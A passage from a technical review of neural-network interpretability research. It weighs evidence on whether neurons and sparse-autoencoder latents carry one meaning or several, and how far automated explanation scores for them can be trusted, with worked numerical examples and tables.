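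The null case for S has a more basic flaw. Gupta and Kumar create it by rotating all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance between patches unchanged. The rotated patches therefore cluster as well as the originals, apart from small differences caused by where k-means starts, and Ŝ should stay near 0.5. Yet they report that Ŝ alone perfectly separated real neurons from null cases in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 (AUC 1.000), which the procedure they describe cannot explain. For the full index, they report an AUC of 0.987 in one place and 0.599 in another. A better null would draw points from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings.

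The ranking of neurons was also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches instead of 50 had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking, and changing CLIP's text encoder produced D scores that had a correlation of 0.21 with the original scores.

Gupta and Kumar also edited the images for ten neurons with a high index, replacing the patch that activated the neuron most strongly in a picture with another patch. A patch from the same group raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting a same-group patch elsewhere in the picture had almost no effect on the activation at the original position.

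These swaps show that the neuron responds differently to the two groups in the same surroundings. But the drop for the other group is surprising, because its patches were also among the neuron's 50 strongest and should have kept the activation high too. Perhaps a patch from the other group activates the neuron strongly only against its original background. Pasting patches from both groups onto the same neutral background would help test this.

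### Appearance, cause and effect can disagree

These methods define a distinct meaning differently. PRISM and the polysemanticity index separate examples by how similar the texts or images are to each other, as measured by an outside model. PURE and DUNE separate them by what caused the unit to activate. A third option is to separate them by how the unit's activation affects the output.

Examples that look different can activate a unit for the same reason. A neuron in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, while PURE's attributions are similar for both. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a concept can be a coherent, reusable piece of information for the model even if people have no natural description for it. If "triangle" is one such concept, separating this neuron's examples by appearance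 would wrongly give it two meanings.

Appearance can also dominate the upstream signals. For two neurons in ResNet-50, many top images came from a single class, lacewings for one neuron and buckeyes for the other. The images in that class had such similar attributions that PURE grouped them separately, which did not match CLIP's grouping of the crops.

Different causes need not lead to different effects, because a unit passes on only one number. In the example with the dog and the maze, later layers receive a 7 from this unit both times and cannot tell from it which picture they are processing. Any difference in effect must come from the other units. Suppose a later unit computes

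max(0, u + p − 8),

where u is our unit's activation and p is the fur signal. On the dog picture this gives 2, and ablating u lowers it to 0. On the maze picture it is 0 with or without u. The same activation therefore matters for one picture and not for the other. If the later unit ignored p, the effects would be equal despite their different causes.

To learn what activates a unit, researchers should group its examples by upstream cause. To predict what an intervention on the unit will do, they should measure the unit's effect on the output for each group.

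Bağcı and colleagues tested one kind of downstream effect in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes captions for images. They found the DUNE subunits that pushed the model towards mentioning a particular object in a picture, such as a cake. Setting these subunits to zero removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects mentioned. The same procedure on the original neurons removed the object from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. Across all the settings tested, the highest product of the removal and retention rates was 0.39 for DUNE, 0.32 for the best SAE and 0.23 for the original neurons. DUNE's subunits are therefore useful for targeted changes, although the unmodified network never uses them separately.

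### SAE latents can have hidden meanings too

Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to avoid having to split each neuron's examples by meaning afterwards. Ideally, each latent has one meaning and each meaning has one latent. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked both conditions in more than 600 SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of the activation did worst on both.

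They point out that an ordinary average over latents treats all of them as equally important. For latent i on input x, they define dominance as

|fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|,

its share of the total activation on that input. They average this over inputs and divide the latents into four equal groups, from most to least dominant. Dominance is very uneven. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often account for 7.8% of the activation.

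Zhang and Wang also changed how a description is tested. Suppose a latent fires for both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", but only on 0.01% of tokens. In a random sample of 100 tokens, there is a 99% chance that neither appears. A description that mentions only Socrates would then get a perfect score for correctly predicting that the latent never fires. Zhang and Wang instead give a language model the description and three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would give the correct order 17% of the time.

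The model got the order right for 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap is small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was about 6 percentage points in BatchTopK SAEs and absent in Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. In 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, the dominant latents were also less likely to fire within a single concept. A lower score on the questions could mean that a latent's one meaning is hard to put into words, but the synthetic test didn't need a language model to judge descriptions.

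The dominant latents were also more redundant. Each latent adds its own direction to the reconstructed activation, and Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. DUNE can produce redundant subunits too, because it splits each neuron separately and two neurons may contain the same concept.

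Some redundant latents are hard to recognize because they fire in different places. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires around "the" and another around possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only 7 times together, so their top examples would suggest two separate functions. Zhang and Wang added each latent's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely on average, by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on the model's internal scale), and their effects on individual prompts were also very similar. Clustering either latent's examples would not have revealed this, because the two latents are similar in how they affect the output.

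## Are neurons as polysemantic as their pooled examples suggested?

If SAE latents can be mixed and redundant too, there is less reason to give up on neurons. Researchers turned to latents largely because people and language models had failed to find a single theme in the inputs that activate a neuron. In late 2026, several groups re-examined neurons in newer language models and concluded that most of these neurons are easier to describe than the older evidence suggested.

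### The evidence against neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Summit visualised. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (October 2023) mentions it alongside a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

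The standard example of superposition also comes from InceptionV1. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

Two studies from 2023 suggested that the problem was widespread. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. OpenAI researchers had a language model describe each neuron and tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

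Neither figure measures how many meanings a neuron has. A rater may be unable to form a hypothesis because the neuron has several meanings, because the examples obscure its only meaning, or because people have no word for it. A description can fail for the same reasons, or because the model that wrote it wasn't good enough.

### One main job for 90% of neuron poles

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had worked on both the car circuit and the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. No later unit reads the combination of dog neurons, so the network was not using it to represent a car. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

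Pictures that contain the V shape but no cat or car would test this explanation. Sorting the neuron's examples by upstream cause, as PURE does, would also test it. If the neuron detects a V, the same upstream units should drive it for cats and for cars, whereas different units should drive it if it adds a cat signal to a car signal.

Cammarata's most informative experiment compared versions of InceptionV1. In the original, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% were. Cammarata then trained the improved network at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions had broader meanings, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If neurons combined unrelated concepts because there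 were too few neurons, the smaller versions should have done this more, but they did not.

The evidence for language models is an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons, where a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

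Counting poles instead of neurons raises the share with one main job. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole. Those two jobs could be unrelated, so most neurons could still have two meanings. How often this matters depends on how many neurons make real use of both signs.

The figure also depends on what counts as related. Cammarata explains most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains as "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron responds to broadens in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last kinds of example would look unrelated to a reader who had not seen how one led to the other. But a neuron could also move from A to B to C in steps that are each easy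 to follow and end up responding to two things that have nothing to do with each other.

### How far into the weak activations?

Cammarata says that the share of poles with one function depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron that detects Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one that detects the Titanic activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In Cammarata's experience, lowering the threshold mostly adds related things.

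Researchers can set the threshold as a percentile of all tokens or as a fraction of the strongest activation, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The table applies both thresholds to the two-concept unit from earlier, which activates strongly on the rare concept A and weakly on the common concept B. The unit's highest activation in a sample of a million tokens is about 29.

| Activations counted | Expected A tokens | Expected B tokens |
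|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum (above about 15) | 67 | 0.03 |
| At least a fifth of the maximum (above about 6) | 1,353 | 248 |
| Top 3% of all tokens (above about 1.4) | 6,200 | 23,800 |
| Every token that activates the unit | 10,000 | 100,000 |

An auditor who set the threshold at half the maximum activation would report that the unit responds only to A, but at the 97th percentile most of the examples would be B. Cammarata prefers to follow each neuron's own range of activations and is somewhat against standardising across neurons, which is reasonable if later layers respond mainly to the largest values. However, the lack of a common standard makes the 90% figure harder for others to reproduce.

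### Removing the weakest 92% of activations

In November 2026, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues measured how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. This one also has a shared expert that processes every token. The experts chosen for each token contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations among these, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

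That figure is an average over tokens. If the loss started at 2, it rose by about 0.06 on average. It might have risen slightly on every token, or by about 6 on one token in a hundred and not at all on the rest. In the second case, the weak activations would be essential for predicting those few tokens.

A small rise in loss is also weak evidence of how many meanings a neuron has. A neuron that fired strongly for cats on some tokens and for cars on others would pass the test, because the researchers would keep its activation both times. We would even expect sparse activations under superposition, since overlapping concepts interfere less when few are present at once.

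In a separate step, Tigges and colleagues studied a neuron's meanings by tracing which upstream neurons drive its activation in a given context and which downstream neurons use its output. They clustered these subcircuits into groups they call modes. PURE sorts examples only by upstream cause, so it would miss a difference in how the network uses the neuron. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

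They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports focusing on strong activations, but a page of top examples covers only a small part of that range.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai studied 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measuring how many neurons it had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold.

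| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have a single function, because a larger model may use more single-purpose neurons for each prediction. But they limit how useful that claim is in practice, since even someone with a perfect label for every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would need about 286,000 of those labels to account for one token.

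The 7.8% figure also excludes the shared expert. With its neurons included, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in the model they tested. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

inneratom-ai raises a further problem with neurons in experts. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, which makes them look unusually selective, but only if researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends. Imagine a neuron that would fire equally strongly on "river" and "contract". If the router sends its expert only texts about geography, all its top examples will be about rivers. Within the model this selectivity is real, because the neuron never processes the other texts, but the router did the sorting.

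For two models of this type, inneratom-ai also grouped the tokens with k-means instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's grouping. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model from the Goodfire study. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may differ.

### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap approached the question by looking at neurons' outputs. A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed list of weights, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. It can therefore add only a multiple of w or −w, whatever made it fire. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines when and how strongly it pushes along this fixed direction. Pushing a model along the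 output directions of selected neurons changed its behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

The neuron that adds "John" on prompts about John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel appears to have two unrelated meanings if we sort its examples by topic, but only one if we look at its output. Looking up the words that w promotes would also give the wrong ones, because the neuron's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it adds −w.

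Shone and Dunlap read outputs this way and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The measure counts only cases where a neuron contributes two concepts at once. Suppose a neuron adds "John" on 600 inputs, where its activation is positive, and "salt" on 400 others, where it is negative. Its rate is 0%, but it contributes two unrelated concepts over the whole dataset, so a single label would be wrong for at least 40% of the inputs. The finding is therefore compatible with neurons having different meanings on different inputs, and with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated texts.

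Shone and Dunlap read outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is also a pooled summary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in one layer changes with each number in an earlier layer. It varies with context, and the J-lens uses its average over many token positions. Multiplying a neuron's output by this average gives the words that the neuron typically promotes.

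Effects that change sign between contexts can cancel in this average, as unit A's did. The lens is also linear, so it gives the same list of words whenever a neuron fires with the same sign, even if later layers use the signal differently. Switching the neuron off in a particular context can reveal such differences.

Some evidence suggests that the averaging does harm. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but it is still one linear map per layer, so it cannot show a neuron's output having different effects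 in different contexts.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

The earliest of these results came from research on circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) shows that two choices of method were responsible for much of the difference in size between circuits made of neurons and circuits made of SAE latents. Researchers had generally believed that neuron circuits would need far more parts because each concept would be spread over many neurons.

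They used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. They scored each unit on 300 pairs of such prompts, averaged the scores, kept the highest-scoring units, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs by setting everything outside it to its mean activation. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, averaged over the test prompts. Then

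faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated).

If the full model's preference is 4, the fully ablated model's is 0 and the circuit's is 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact, so a good circuit scores near 0.

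The first choice is where to measure a neuron. Earlier comparisons used a layer's output, after a matrix has mixed its neurons together. A single active neuron then appears as thousands of small values, so a computation by a few neurons looks as if it involves the whole layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

The attribution method accounts for the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. With it, neurons still looked somewhat less sparse than latents. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient after replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same value on that input. When the network multiplies two numbers, RelP also halves the gradient. For 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times input would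 give each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 3, so the scores add up to the product.

With both changes, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 14,336) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons were about as sparse as latents. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

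Two hundred neurons are enough here, while Gemma 3 needs up to 286,000 on each token, because the two tests differ. Arora and colleagues only required the model to choose between two forms of a verb, and they held the other neurons at their means, which preserves whatever those neurons contribute on every prompt. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before.

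The circuit result does not show how many meanings a neuron has either. One of the 200 neurons in the verb agreement circuit could also belong to circuits for unrelated tasks. To find out, researchers would need to trace the circuits for many tasks and check how often the same neuron appears in a different role.

### Objections and a possible reconciliation

Three researchers objected soon after Cammarata's essay appeared, before the November papers. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the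 public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

The November papers partly answer Potts, because they contain measurements that others can check. Hilton's objection is harder to answer by counting meanings. Knowing that a neuron detects the Titanic is a small part of knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer, so researchers could understand very little of the network even if 90% of poles had one meaning. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that combinations matter a good deal. The two usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

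testingthewaters asks what text the Goodfire results rest on, and lists kinds of text that might give different ones:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish, and the rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

In a dataset without storm reports, the Colorado neuron would appear to have one mode instead of two. Similarly, a neuron with a second function that appears only in jailbreaks would seem to have just one function on ordinary text, and the hidden function might be the important one for safety research.

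The two sides may also be partly describing different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that a well-trained model with no spare capacity will compress concepts in the residual stream but not in its neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles. There is much less pressure for each neuron to represent several concepts. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into components, also found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

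If Linsefors is right, SAEs trained on the residual stream could be solving a real problem even if most neurons have one meaning. The circuit sizes are consistent with this, since the circuits were small when Arora and colleagues measured the neurons directly and large when they measured what the neurons wrote to the residual stream. But the residual-stream circuits would also be large without any superposition if the mixing step only made each neuron's signal hard to see.

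### Counting one neuron's concepts

The following neuron is invented, loosely modelled on the one that adds "John". It fires on four kinds of text.

| Text | Activation | Word it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| John the Ripper | Strong, positive | "John" |
| The fourth Gospel | Strong, positive | "John" |
| Recipes | Strong, negative | "salt" |
| Lists of English kings | Weak, positive | "John" |

The number of concepts depends on which rows count and how the researcher groups them.

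| Activations counted | Grouped by word promoted | Grouped by topic of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, positive only | 1 | 2 |
| Strong, both signs | 2 | 3 |
| All | 2 | 4 |

Instead of listing topics, one could say that the neuron responds positively whenever "John" is a likely next word, which turns the three topics with positive activations into one concept. Cammarata found that this happens with real neurons. An automated tool reported that the Titanic neuron served unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

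The 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 are difficult to compare because the models, the tools for writing descriptions and the criteria for success all changed. Applying the 2026 audit to the older language models would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. It would be most useful if the raters fixed the threshold in advance and reported separate results for each sign and for the input and output views. They could also rate random directions without knowing which were which. Annotators of BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, so a high score for neurons would mean much more if random directions scored far lower under the same rules.

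## Does a high explanation score show that the summary is right?

People cannot check labels for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers usually have language models write and grade the labels. In this approach, called automated interpretability, one model writes a short description of a unit based on some of its examples. Another model uses the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. The explanation score measures how well those predictions match the real activations.

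The best-known early example is OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the descriptions. OpenAI rated about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable. Most descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the description covers most of a neuron's strongest activations, which is a much narrower claim than that the description is right.

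Researchers now use several tests.

| Test | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decides whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage | How well it separates activating from non-activating passages |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description | How well it separates correctly marked passages from others |
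| Intervention | Reads text that the network wrote while researchers altered the unit | How much more likely the text makes the description |
| Intruder | Sees five passages but no description, and picks the one on which the unit does not fire | Share of correct choices |

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), partly to reduce cost. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 passages per latent and the same scoring model, would cost about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing, and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time.

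Simulation scores depend mostly on large activations. Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 1, and the scoring model predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.99, although the model missed one of the two tokens that activated the unit.

### Testing a description on the examples it came from

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most. For scoring, they often mixed strongly activating excerpts with random ones, because a neuron may not fire at all in a small random sample. Both the description and the test then depend on strongly activating excerpts.

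The two-concept unit from earlier shows what can go wrong. It fires strongly on concept A, which occurs on 1% of tokens, and weakly on concept B, which occurs on 10%. The table gives each label's balanced accuracy on a single-token detection test. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of activating tokens that the label covers) and specificity (the share of non-activating tokens that it excludes).

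| Label | Activating tokens from the top 20 | Activating tokens from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| "A or B" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A broad category covering 30% of all tokens, including A and B | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A model that saw only the top 20 tokens would write the label "A", and a test on the top 20 would give that label a perfect score. On the whole range, the same label is barely better than guessing. The top-20 test also cannot distinguish "A" from the correct label, "A or B".

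Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in real latents. They scored descriptions of more than 500 latents on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions written from top examples had higher specificity but lower sensitivity than those written from examples across the whole range, and their sensitivity fell faster as activations got weaker. Scoring on only the strongest examples would have hidden this. But descriptions written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

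A test can also fail to detect that a description is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". The 2023 scores used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%, so the wrong half of the description would almost never affect the score.

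### When almost every latent is silent

Even a description with an excellent score may be far too inaccurate to replace the unit it describes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of a network with descriptions. They trained a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 could be active on any token. They then gave a language model each latent's description and the text so far, and had it predict how strongly the latent would fire.

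On each token, 32,736 latents should be silent. If the predictions have a specificity of 99%, the expected number of false activations is

0.01 × 32,736 ≈ 327,

about ten times the number of latents that are really active. The table assumes that the predictions also find all 32 active latents.

| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|
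| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

On a detection test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a summary with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity would score 99.5% accuracy. Activations are far more common in this test than in ordinary text, so false positives, the errors that matter most here, barely lower the score.

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%. To remove false activations, they rescaled each latent's predictions to match how often and how strongly it really fires, and kept only the 32 highest predictions on each token. This also removed many correct predictions. When they replaced every latent's activations with the predicted ones, the model predicted text about as well as a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data, which was similar to setting the layer's output to zero. The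 transcoder caused some of this damage, since even with its real activations the model was only as good as one trained on 25% of the data.

The 80% figure reflects both the descriptions and the model that made predictions from them. That model was Llama 3 8B, which is small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same descriptions. When the researchers used a different target for the rescaling, the rewritten model also did better than one with the layer set to zero.

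### Precision, recall and causal effect in 2023

Huang and co-authors sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose OpenAI descriptions scored at least 0.8, and tested those descriptions. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description.

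The neurons fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall). The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1), but all the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

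Some of the errors come from ambiguous wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that this could mean pizza ingredients, Italian food or both, and the score depends on which meaning the scoring model applies.

They also used activation patching to test whether the network uses the neurons as described. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should answer 2024. If some neurons carry the year, patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For several concepts, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept. They then patched the highest-ranked neurons and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

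On most tasks, these neurons did no better than the same number of random neurons, although descriptions about numbers did better than random. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did far better on all the tasks, so the layers did contain neurons with the right effect. However, that comparison had the advantage of using the test sentences. Swapping a single neuron never changed an answer as predicted, which limits what any description of one neuron could have achieved on these tasks.

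These results concern one old model and GPT-4 as it was in 2023, but predicting when a unit fires is still different from predicting what it does. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. In their tests, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score may therefore mean only that the description is about the unit's input when its output would be easier to describe.

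### Untrained networks get high scores too

A stricter check is to run the whole procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model before training
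- the model with its trained weights replaced by random ones of the same mean and variance, either with or without its original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model received random numbers as input, so that a word looked different each time it appeared

For each SAE, they had a language model describe 100 latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control's scores were close to chance. On common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the trained and random versions were also closer to each other than to the control. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

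The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn latents that fire on a single word and are easy to describe. Scores fell in the control, which removed this consistency. So a high score can show that a description predicts when a latent fires, but not that the latent reflects anything the network learned.

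Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in random models, latents kept firing on one or a few tokens. They claim only that average scores don't reveal whether SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. All their results come from one family of models.

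### How much depends on the pipeline?

Scores can also change when the network and the unit stay the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored about 250 latents per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing one step of the pipeline at a time. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used purity, which measures whether a latent's high activations are limited to the concept in its description.

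To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation,

(variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents).

It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes. When it is near 0, a latent's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
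|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

For simulation on this model, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The type of SAE never accounted for more than 11% on either model. When the examples were redrawn, the ten highest-scoring latents on simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random lists would. Picking the "best" latents from a single run would therefore mostly select latents that had scored well by chance.

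A low value for text source is harder to interpret, because a latent may really behave differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between SAE types cannot be trusted if they come from one corpus and one draw. That may be too strict for averages over many latents, because independent errors from the draw mostly cancel. The largest difference they found between two SAE types was 0.44 standard deviations. With about 250 latents of each type, that is about five standard errors, so the draw alone is unlikely to explain it. A change of corpus is a greater problem, since it can shift all the latents' scores together. The mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora. The study also used the same scoring model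 and the same layer of each network throughout, so it may have missed other sources of variance.

### Scoring well without the description

The way researchers prepare a test can even give away the answers. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for one SAE in GPT-2 small. Its activating examples are 17-token excerpts centred on the strongest activation, like the noise traces that we shifted to put their largest values in the middle. Chen (2026) examined 500 random latents in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* and found that the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of activating examples. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.

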